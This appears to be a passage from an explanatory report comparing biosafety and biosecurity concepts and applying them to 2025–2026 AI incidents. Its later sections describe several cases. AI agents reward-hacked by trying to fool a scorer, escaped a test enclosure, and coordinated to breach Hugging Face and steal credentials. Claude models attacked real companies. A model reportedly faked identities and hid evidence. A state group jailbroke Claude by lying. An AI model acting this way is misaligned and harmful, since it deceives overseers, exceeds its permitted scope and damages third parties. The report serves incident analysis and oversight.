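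But the list depends heavily on who kept records and who asked for them. It has 55 events from 2002 or later and only 16 from the previous quarter-century. Manheim and Lewis think older records are missing, although research on possible biological weapons also grew after 2001. Many events are known only because a campaign group requested American universities' records for a few years. A separate review of medical papers on infections at work included just three of the 71. The anonymous Belgian survey found 74 to 95 infections besides the three already public.

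Deliberate acts probably go unreported for different reasons than accidents do. A laboratory may hide an accident to protect its funding, but a government that tests a weapon on prisoners is hiding a crime, and it can keep the records secret for decades. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to carry out biological attacks in the 1990s, and investigators learned of these attempts only after the cult carried out a chemical attack. Correcting both counts by the same factor would therefore make little sense.

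There is also no suitable denominator for turning the count into a rate. For accidents, researchers can at least try to count laboratory-years. For accidents in secret weapons programmes, they would need to know how many programmes exist and how large they are. For attacks, they would need to know how many people have considered carrying one out.

The largest event on the list, the return of H1N1 flu in 1977, shows how much can depend on how a single event is classified. The virus had disappeared from people in 1957. It came back in May 1977 in north-east China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world, infecting millions of people. Most of those who fell ill were under about 21, because older people had some immunity from the 1950s or earlier. The virus's genes were nearly identical to those of strains from around 1950. A flu virus that had been circulating for 27 years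 would have changed a great deal, so this one had almost certainly spent that time in a freezer.

Researchers disagree about how the virus got out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats the case as an accidental release during laboratory work, but notes that many samples were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of viruses weakened for live vaccines. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* describes a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial as most likely. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* attributes the virus's return to probable human negligence, and notes that a WHO meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a related virus.

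Manheim and Lewis list the 1977 flu as an accident, but they also mention deliberate release as a reasonable theory. An accident seems much more likely, because nobody has produced good evidence of an attack and the virus would have been a poor weapon. Still, the comparison between accidents and attacks depends on this one entry out of 71. Accidents have infected far more people than attacks if the 1977 flu is counted as an accident, and the reverse is true if it is counted as an attack.

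Even if the 1977 flu outbreak was an accident, it is unclear how to use it in an estimate. If the virus escaped from a vaccine trial, it may not have infected any laboratory worker on the job, so it wouldn't belong in a rate of infections per laboratory-year. Fouchier similarly argued that the case can't show what would happen in a modern level 3 laboratory, because flu research in 1977 used limited containment. But an estimate that leaves it out excludes the only event on the list that spread around the world.

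A count of harm can understate the danger of near misses. In 2004 and 2005, a company mailed out kits for testing whether laboratories could identify flu strains, and mistakenly included the virus that caused the 1957 pandemic. About 6,500 laboratories received it, and hardly anyone born after 1968 had immunity. In April 2005, CDC and WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and nobody is known to have caught the virus. The mailing adds nothing to a count of infections, but it may have come closer to starting a pandemic than dozens of needlesticks that made one worker ill.

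Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that laboratory accidents are the most common kind of event, but think it much less likely that accidents are the most worrying. That seems right, because one rare event could do more harm than all the frequent ones combined, even though the frequent ones provide most of the data.

### Whether a number attracts attention

Calculating one risk could draw attention away from others that haven't been calculated. Scientists can check whether four divided by 2,044 is 0.2%, argue about a factor of ten and publish a correction. They can do much less with a statement that theft is unlikely but possible. In the gain-of-function debate, two detailed estimates of accidents attracted detailed replies, while Lipsitch and Inglesby said many scientists dismissed the deliberate misuse of published methods "out of hand".

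The risks with better data haven't always received more attention. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed laws and spent billions of dollars without a credible estimate of the chance of another attack. GovAI has complained that assessments of AI and biology focus on deliberate misuse and neglect accidents, even though accidents are easier to count. A frightening event or an obvious villain can apparently influence politicians as much as a risk estimate can, though technical reviewers probably give more weight to the estimate.

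Supporters of scoring both risks can argue that managers already compare them whenever they set a budget. If a laboratory spends $900,000 on ventilation and $100,000 on staff checks, its managers have made a judgement about the two risks, even if they never wrote it down. Giving a rough range for each risk would let other people challenge that judgement. It could also show that the decision doesn't depend on exactly how often theft is attempted. If staff checks would be worth their cost even with one attempt every 1,000 years, the managers don't need to agree on whether to expect one every 50 years or every 500.

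One argument against a single scale is that it makes estimates look equally reliable when they may not be. An official may add two numbers together even though one comes from 2,044 laboratory-years of reports and the other from a conversation among six experts. An attack estimate can also go out of date as soon as attackers learn about a new defence. And a single score hides differences that people care about. A risk that kills ten people every year has the same expected toll as a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 10 million, but most governments would want to treat them differently.

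A committee would probably do better to measure harm on one scale and keep the likelihoods separate. It can compare the worst results of a spill and a theft directly, because a death counts the same whoever caused it. For likelihood, it can use a measured rate for accidents and a threshold like Gryphon's for attacks, and state how much evidence supports each. This doesn't produce a total, but a total would depend mostly on a guess and so wouldn't be much help.

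### What AI tests measure

Tests of AI systems can also produce rates that look more general than they are. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with safeguards switched off. That is about 8% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The rate also depends on the unit, since counting actions instead of runs gives about 16 per 100 runs.

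This is something like the first number in an escape estimate, the rate at which something goes wrong inside the laboratory. Estimating real harm would also require knowing how often an unsanctioned action gets past the other controls and how much damage it then does. A test with the safeguards off deliberately leaves out those controls, which is useful for learning what the system does without them. But a company that divided the 8% by 100 to allow for its safeguards would be making the same kind of assumption as Fouchier, unless it had tested those safeguards.

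The rate also depends on the tasks, and nobody knows how closely AISI's tasks resemble the mix in ordinary use. Suppose a company's customers run a similar system a million times a day. At AISI's rate of 8%, about 80,000 of those runs would include unsanctioned actions. But if most customers are asking for meeting summaries, which give the system few chances to exceed its instructions, the real rate could be far lower. It could also be higher for customers who give the system broad access and leave it unattended overnight.

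The closest thing to a measured rate for misuse comes from a randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It gave beginners either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and asked them to complete laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Each group had about 75 people, so four people finished with AI and five finished without it.

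The result is only mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. With so few successes, chance could hide a real benefit or hindrance, and developers have since released much stronger models. Still, random assignment makes the study a fairer test of whether AI helps beginners than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

What the trial can't measure is how many people will try to do harm. The number of successful attacks in a year depends on

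number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success,

and the trial concerns only the second of these. Suppose, generously to the attackers, that finishing the tasks were enough for an attack and that 5% of those who tried succeeded. With ten attempts a year, there would be a successful attack about every two years. With one attempt every ten years, there would be one about every 200 years. The trial fits both cases equally well. In reality an attacker would need to do much more than the participants did, so the 5% isn't an estimate of success either.

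The number of attempted attacks may also change with the technology. More people may try if they come to believe that AI will help them, even if it helps very little, and fewer may try if companies report suspicious users to the police. Multiplying the trial's result by a fixed number of would-be attackers would repeat the mistake the National Research Council criticised in 2008.

Both results are more useful for comparison, as when Gryphon compared one virus with another. AISI could run the same tasks with the safeguards on, or with the next model, and see whether the 8% figure changes. Researchers could repeat the trial with newer models and more people. If the rate of unsanctioned actions doubled on the same tasks, a developer would have good reason to investigate before release, even without knowing how many real incidents to expect. A fall in the rate would be harder to interpret, because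 the newer model might have detected the test.

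## Do "biosafety" and "biosecurity" mean the same thing to everyone?

"Biosecurity" has different correct meanings in different fields, so a count of biosecurity incidents depends on who is counting. A laboratory's security officer would include a stolen tube of anthrax bacteria. An official in New Zealand might include a beetle in a shipping container, even though nobody stole it or planned to do harm with it.

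### Farms, modified organisms and national security

The agricultural meaning of biosecurity is older than the laboratory one. NTI traces it to the 1980s and considers it the main meaning in many parts of the world, especially places like Southeast Asia, where farming is important and new diseases often emerge from nature.

The New Zealand government's *Biosecurity Act 1993* is about keeping out, eradicating and managing "pests and unwanted organisms". Under the Act, goods are a risk if there is reason to suspect they carry an organism that could harm people or the country's natural and physical resources. The importer's intentions don't matter, so infested fruit is a biosecurity problem whether a tourist forgot it in her bag or a smuggler hid it. The Act also provides for "containment facilities", which hold organisms that should not become established in New Zealand. Biosecurity in the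 Act therefore includes containment, which laboratory staff would class as biosafety.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has a similar definition. Its multilingual term base entry, *biosecurity* (2019), covers the management of all biological and environmental risks associated with food and agriculture, including food safety, animal diseases that people can catch, and the release of genetically modified organisms.

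International environmental law puts modified organisms under biosafety instead. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers the safe transfer, handling and use of living organisms modified with modern biotechnology. The United Nations' thesaurus entry *Biosafety* defines the word entirely in terms of such organisms. By that definition, an ordinary *Shigella* culture in a hospital freezer isn't a biosafety matter, because nobody has modified it, but a sack of modified maize seed may be. FAO would call the release of the same maize a biosecurity matter.

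China uses biosecurity in a much broader sense, as part of national security. The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) treats it as a condition of the whole country, in which the state can deal with dangerous biological agents, people and ecosystems are not under threat, and biotechnology can develop steadily. The law applies to eight areas:

- epidemics among people, animals and plants;
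- research and development in biotechnology;
- laboratories that handle pathogens;
- human genetic resources and other biological resources;
- invasive species and biodiversity;
- microbes that resist drugs;
- bioterrorism and biological weapons;
- other activities related to biosecurity.

The list covers accidents, deliberate attacks and hazards that adapt, and its last item could cover almost anything else. If an American and a Chinese official agreed to cooperate on biosecurity, the American might be thinking of stolen pathogens, while the Chinese official might also be thinking of invasive plants.

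### Translating the two words

Many languages don't separate safety from security as English does. The table collects translations from UN and FAO term bases, official documents and a translators' glossary. In each row, at least one term appears in both columns.

| Language | Words for biosafety | Words for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| French | *biosécurité*, *sécurité biologique* | *biosécurité*, *sécurité biologique*, *sûreté biologique* or *biosûreté* |
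| Spanish | *bioseguridad* | *bioseguridad*, *bioprotección*, *biocustodia* |
| Chinese | 生物安全 (*shengwu anquan*) | 生物安全, 生物安保 (*shengwu anbao*), 生物保障 (*shengwu baozhang*) |
| Russian | биобезопасность (*biobezopasnost*) | биобезопасность, биологическая безопасность (*biologicheskaya bezopasnost*), биозащита (*biozashchita*) |

French causes particular trouble because *sécurité* looks like "security" but often means "safety". InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, translates biosafety as *biosécurité* and gives the same French word for biosecurity, alongside three different English definitions. *Sécurité et sûreté biologiques* (2008), from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Implementation Support Unit, instead uses *sécurité biologique* for biosafety and *sûreté biologique* for biosecurity. But FAO gives *sécurité biologique* as the French for biosecurity. If one translator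 put "biosecurity" into French using FAO's term and another translated it back using the support unit's vocabulary, the result would be "biosafety".

The support unit's own paper contains a mix-up of this kind. Its section on biosecurity quotes a 2003 agreement on measures to keep dangerous materials away from people who might misuse them. The French text of the agreement calls these measures *sécurité biologique*, which is supposed to mean biosafety. Readers can still work out what the members meant, because the sentence describes what the measures are for.

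Spanish and Chinese have newer words for biosecurity, but people don't use them consistently. In Spanish, InforMEA uses *biocustodia*, FAO uses *bioseguridad*, and the translators' glossary entry "bioprotección biosecurity" gives *bioprotección*. In Chinese, FAO lists both 生物安保, whose second half suggests guarding something, and the general word 生物安全. InforMEA uses 生物保障 instead.

English versions of China's law vary too. The official translation refers to the "biosecurity" of laboratories, whereas China Justice Observer's *China's First Biosecurity Law* (2020) calls the same subject "laboratory biosafety". A machine translation published by NIAID (2024), a US government research institute, switches between the two words. The Chinese title uses a word that covers both, so it's hard to call any of these versions wrong.

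InforMEA's Russian terms for "biosafety" and "biosecurity" differ mainly in that one is a shortened form of the other. FAO changed its preferred Russian word for biosecurity in July 2024.

### The European study of 2013

A bioterrorist attack would require police officers, vets, doctors and microbiologists to work together quickly. Andersson, Tomuzia and colleagues (2013), in *Separated by a Common Language*, studied whether these professions use the same vocabulary. They asked experts for important terms, especially those used between professions, and built a database of 683 entries. The 543 entries with English definitions covered only 401 terms, because some terms had more than one definition. The researchers also compared a few key terms in seven languages. German, for example, used the same word for biosafety and biosecurity, while Danish had two.

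"Threat" can mean a sign of possible violence, an intention and ability to do harm, or anything that might quickly cause a crisis, including a natural disease. "Risk assessment" also has different meanings. International food-safety guidelines include identifying the hazard as part of it, while animal-health guidelines treat this as a separate step. A food inspector and a vet who were both asked for a risk assessment could therefore produce different reports, and each might think the other had misunderstood the request.

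The project held a workshop where people from several organisations tried to agree on definitions with help from professional terminologists. But Andersson and colleagues came to doubt that shared definitions would solve the problem. They thought a joint definition of a word such as "biosecurity" would be so broad that it probably wouldn't match how people use it in practice. They recommended that people learn how other professions use a word, avoid relying on jargon, and state in each document which meaning they intend.

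Some disputes over words are also disputes over who does the work, which better definitions won't settle. For example, by some definitions only the police carry out a "threat assessment", so they may object if a health agency says it is doing one.

The study compared definitions, not conversations, so it can't show how often people misunderstand each other. Andersson and colleagues cite an evaluation of a 2010 exercise, which observed that uncertainty about definitions may delay a coordinated response. They give the difference between bioterrorism and biocrime as an example. This is plausible, since the choice of word might decide which police unit takes charge. But there doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a treaty failing, or an outbreak spreading, because somebody confused biosafety with biosecurity. People may usually notice the confusion once they discuss details, or they may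 not record it when it causes trouble.

The support unit's paper describes one situation where confusion could matter. A package of dangerous pathogens needs a clear label for safety, so that handlers know what is inside, but the label is also a security risk because it might attract a thief. A French rule that only demanded *biosécurité* during transport would leave the courier unsure what to do. A rule that specified the label and limited who could know the route would be much easier to follow, whatever its title.

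### Renaming the AI institutes

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security in discussions of AI too. A proposal to cooperate on AI *anquan* could concern models that make dangerous mistakes, hackers who attack them, or both. English has separate words, but the name of a government AI institute doesn't reliably indicate which of these problems it works on.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the institute's stated goal was to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials.

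The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promising that the institute's work "won't change". But it also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a new team on criminal misuse. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. The institute's stated remit had therefore changed, though its daily work may have changed less, because its chair said it had focused on security from the start.

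The institute still looks for misalignment, even though many people would call that a safety problem. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves". Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos, without being specifically told to, reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence.

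The AI Security Institute also works on misuse. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In its mission statement, the institute promises governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, without choosing between safety and security.

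In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described CAISI as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which lists CAISI's duties, supports both readings. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which sounds like the work of a safety institute. But it also assesses foreign competitors' systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The list doesn't include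 accidents or loss of control over American systems, though a test of a model's hacking ability would be relevant to both.

A related American group dropped the word "safety" from its name a year later. NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the consortium will now concentrate on innovation and adoption but continue "some of its previous work", a phrase that leaves unclear which projects have ended.

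Budgets probably affect the work of these bodies more than their names do. In May 2026 the British institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million that year. The £360 million may cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

### Shared words and shared duties

Governments can work together without using the same word. The British AI Security Institute signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information about what advanced models can do, exchange research findings and develop common testing practices. The agreement also allows staff exchanges. Each side can check whether the other is doing these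 things without settling whether they count as safety or security.

Biological laws can also work without defining these terms. New Zealand's Biosecurity Act defines "biosecurity clearance" and "biosecurity database" but not "biosecurity", and the Cartagena Protocol doesn't define "biosafety". Officials can still apply both because each specifies which organisms it covers and what people must do. In 2003, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that national measures to secure pathogens were valuable, even though one proposal that year was to reach an understanding of what "biosecurity" meant.

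Shared duties therefore seem more important than shared words, but names can still affect who gets money and what people expect. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that would use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab could be useful in a natural outbreak as well as an attack. CAISI's list of duties includes "biosecurity" as a national-security risk, between cybersecurity and chemical weapons. A scientist who saw only the word might expect the lab and CAISI to want the same research.

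A list of duties can also contain ambiguous words. If two AI institutes promised each other a "risk assessment" of every new model, they could have the same problem as the food inspector and the vet. They would do better to agree to test whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, and to tell each other within a week if it does. Staff could carry out that agreement whether they called the work safety, security or *anquan*.

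## Can the categories sort real AI incidents?

A company that discovers an AI incident has to decide who will handle it, often before anyone knows whether it was an attack, an accident or something a model did without being asked. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 test how much the categories help with that decision, and the first is easy to classify.

### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic staff detected suspicious activity that turned out to be espionage, which the company reported two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss writes that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safety training by lying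 about who they were and why they wanted help. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work by itself.

This was misuse, because people wanted to spy and the safeguard that failed was meant to stop Claude from helping them. Claude's large share of the work doesn't change that, because it was doing what its users asked. Claude was a little like the supplier that mailed plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris in 1995, since both gave something dangerous to a customer who lied.

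The response was also what one would expect for misuse. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates such cases, took this one. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added filters to detect abuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

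In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents reached the internet through a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

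Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The company had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found evidence that the intruders were probably the company's own agents.

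OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and roughly 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

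Nobody at OpenAI wanted any of this. The harder question is what the agents were trying to do.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably couldn't complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other.

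The agents looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI hadn't installed such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, without accessing Hugging Face.

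METR studied the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had both motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

Either motive counts as reward hacking, but the remedy depends on the motive. Keeping answers off the internet would help against agents that look for solutions but do little about agents that try to deceive whatever is checking them. Deception is the more worrying habit in a system that people need to supervise.

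The case for calling the agents misaligned rests on good evidence that they pursued unintended aims, though the motive figures are not the strongest part of that evidence. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and many of them acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, although nobody had given them the aim of helping other agents cheat.

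The evidence doesn't show that the agents were hostile to people. METR found that their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the automated scorer, and it saw only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative, although the agents were already using computers they had broken into. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it.

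METR's evidence has limits. Its researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records because they were so long, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them. OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR's remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

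In its own review, OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this behavior. This is more direct evidence that selection in training was part of the cause than METR's earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could show only that the finished model cheated.

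### Whether it was really a containment accident

Some writers describe the attack mainly as an accident. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, files it under "accidental cyberattacks", and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* uses the same phrase. On this reading, OpenAI put powerful hacking systems in a weak enclosure, gave some of them impossible tasks and didn't react when they began to get out.

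The history before July supports this. Agents had started leaving each other messages by 12 May, and some had reached the internet by 26 May. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this around then. On 27 June an alarm led staff to agents using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After finding on 5 July that agents had taken control of the service, staff took it offline, rebuilt it and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company failed to act on.

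A biosafety officer would recognise a run of near misses. If a laboratory found a pathogen outside its cabinet three times in two months and kept working, it would be to blame for any infection that followed, regardless of how one viewed the pathogen.

An OpenAI experiment also gives some support to the accident reading. When OpenAI ran models with the instructions and software that come with its ordinary products, their tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests the test conditions contributed a lot. But the experiment was preliminary, and OpenAI may not have tested the model behind most of the attack, which it had blocked its own researchers from using.

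Reading the incident as an accident explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they went there. Spores that escape through a missing filter haven't looked for the gap, and they can't be told to stay inside. OpenAI needed a better enclosure, but its models would also look for a way out of the next one. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges both problems, describing the containment failure and calling the agents' behaviour misaligned.

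### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a simulation. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, they were connected and could reach real systems without having to escape from anything.

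Human error played a larger part in Anthropic's incidents than in OpenAI's, and Anthropic concludes that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also attributes them to misconfiguration, though it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. However, the same mistake affected three models, and they behaved quite differently from one another.

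Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. Early on, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into one company, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

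Calling all six runs configuration errors would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding which model to trust with a similar job. But the difference does not show that newer models behave better, because the three models faced different situations, as Anthropic acknowledges. The search also counted only runs in which a model broke into something, so it would have excluded any run in which a model noticed the mistake early and left the real company alone.

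Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the models that knowingly continued did so because they believed the real system was part of the exercise. In its detailed account, Anthropic gives that explanation for only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. The other two look more like misalignment, or at least a failure to care whether the system was real or part of the exercise. Anthropic was planning a review by METR, which could help settle this.

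This incident resembles the espionage case because, in both, Claude attacked real organisations while holding a false belief about why it was doing so. Spies deceived Claude in 2025, while the false belief in 2026 came from Anthropic's own instructions. Someone who examined only the model might find much the same fault in both cases, and training Claude to check whether a target has really agreed to a test could help with both. But the people behind the two cases had very different intentions, and only the espionage case also requires catching the people responsible.

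### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That description isn't enough to categorize the incident. If a user sent the agent to get the files, the incident was misuse. If somebody had left the files exposed and the agent opened them during an ordinary task, it was closer to an accident. If the agent had detected that access was prohibited and bypassed the restriction, it was misalignment, even if the agent's only goal was to answer a question.

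WHO's 2024 definition of laboratory biosecurity avoids this difficulty because it covers unauthorised access, whether accidental or intentional. Whichever of the three accounts is correct, the Medicare case is a security incident by that standard, and the people responsible for the files would have to close the gap and find out what the agent had read. Its seriousness would depend on what the files contained, since patients' records are much more sensitive than a draft payment schedule.

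### The cases under four schemes

The table shows how each of the four ways of dividing risk would treat the cases.

| Case | By intent | As one managed risk | By possible harm | As an adaptive hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Misuse | Ban the users, warn the targets and improve the filters | Severe, since the targets included government agencies | Poor fit, because the adversaries were people |
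| Hugging Face | Accident by OpenAI's intent, misalignment by the agents' | Fix the test, the enclosure and the training together | Severe, since the agents could attack real companies | Good fit, because training had rewarded similar behaviour |
| Anthropic's tests | Accident, with possible misalignment in some runs | Fix the instructions, the network and the contract with the partner | Severe, for the same reason as Hugging Face | Little evidence either way |
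| Medicare files | Depends on what the user asked and what the agent knew | Close the gap and check what the agent read | Depends on the contents | Depends on whether the agent had adapted to an earlier restriction |

Sorting by intent works well for the espionage campaign, but the test incidents fit more than one category. It also doesn't account for the effects on victims. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but his staff still had to rebuild machines and replace stolen credentials, just as they would after a theft by a foreign government. Intent matters more to the police and to anyone deciding who should pay.

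OpenAI's missed warnings are a good argument for managing the risks together. One team saw the agents' messages in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand their importance in July. A shared system might have connected that team with those leaders. It wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the staff on call in June had linked the alarm to the agents' message board but let the test continue.

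Classifying by harm would have helped if the companies had graded their tests by what the model could do if it got out. They would then have put both sets of tests under strict controls, without having to predict a misunderstanding with a partner or a conspiracy among agents. Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional targets can look low-risk, but the danger came from the model being tested.

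The Hugging Face attack is a single case, but it is also evidence on whether to think of such systems as evolving or as planning. OpenAI closed the agents' first route when it rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another. Two days is very little time for selection to produce a new ability, so the agents seem to have worked out the second route as they went. Training had probably taught them the general habit of looking for other routes.

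### Who acted afterwards

Hugging Face's first problem was a safeguard against misuse that hindered its investigation. Its staff wanted AI help to reconstruct the attack, but the commercial models' filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. The staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers instead and pieced together about 17,600 events. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. A team that judged such filters only by how many attacks they blocked would never have noticed that they also hindered defenders.

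OpenAI's response involved teams from across the company, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI still treats security and alignment as different kinds of work, since its report has a separate chapter of lessons for each. But it says that the behaviour of AI agents doesn't "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is centralising its incident response. It will add a misalignment procedure to its existing safety incident plan, setting out which teams must take part and who can order a pause.

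OpenAI has also changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. Monitoring software now looks for signs of misbehaviour in the models' reasoning and actions. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the alarm in June would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement after studying the attack.

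Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. On 27 July it notified its partner and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", which means looking for faults in the process without punishing whoever made the mistake, as a good laboratory does after a needlestick. The OECD entry also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training, and Anthropic announced its next steps under the title *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

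Neither company seems to have merged its safety and security staff. Both have kept their specialists and tried to make sure the right ones hear about an incident early. Anthropic still reports on misuse separately from its work on the test incidents, and published another report on malicious users in September 2026.

A developer that investigates itself also chooses the label, and "operational failure" is more comfortable to admit than "misaligned model". METR has therefore called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing a narrower one that establishes the basic facts.
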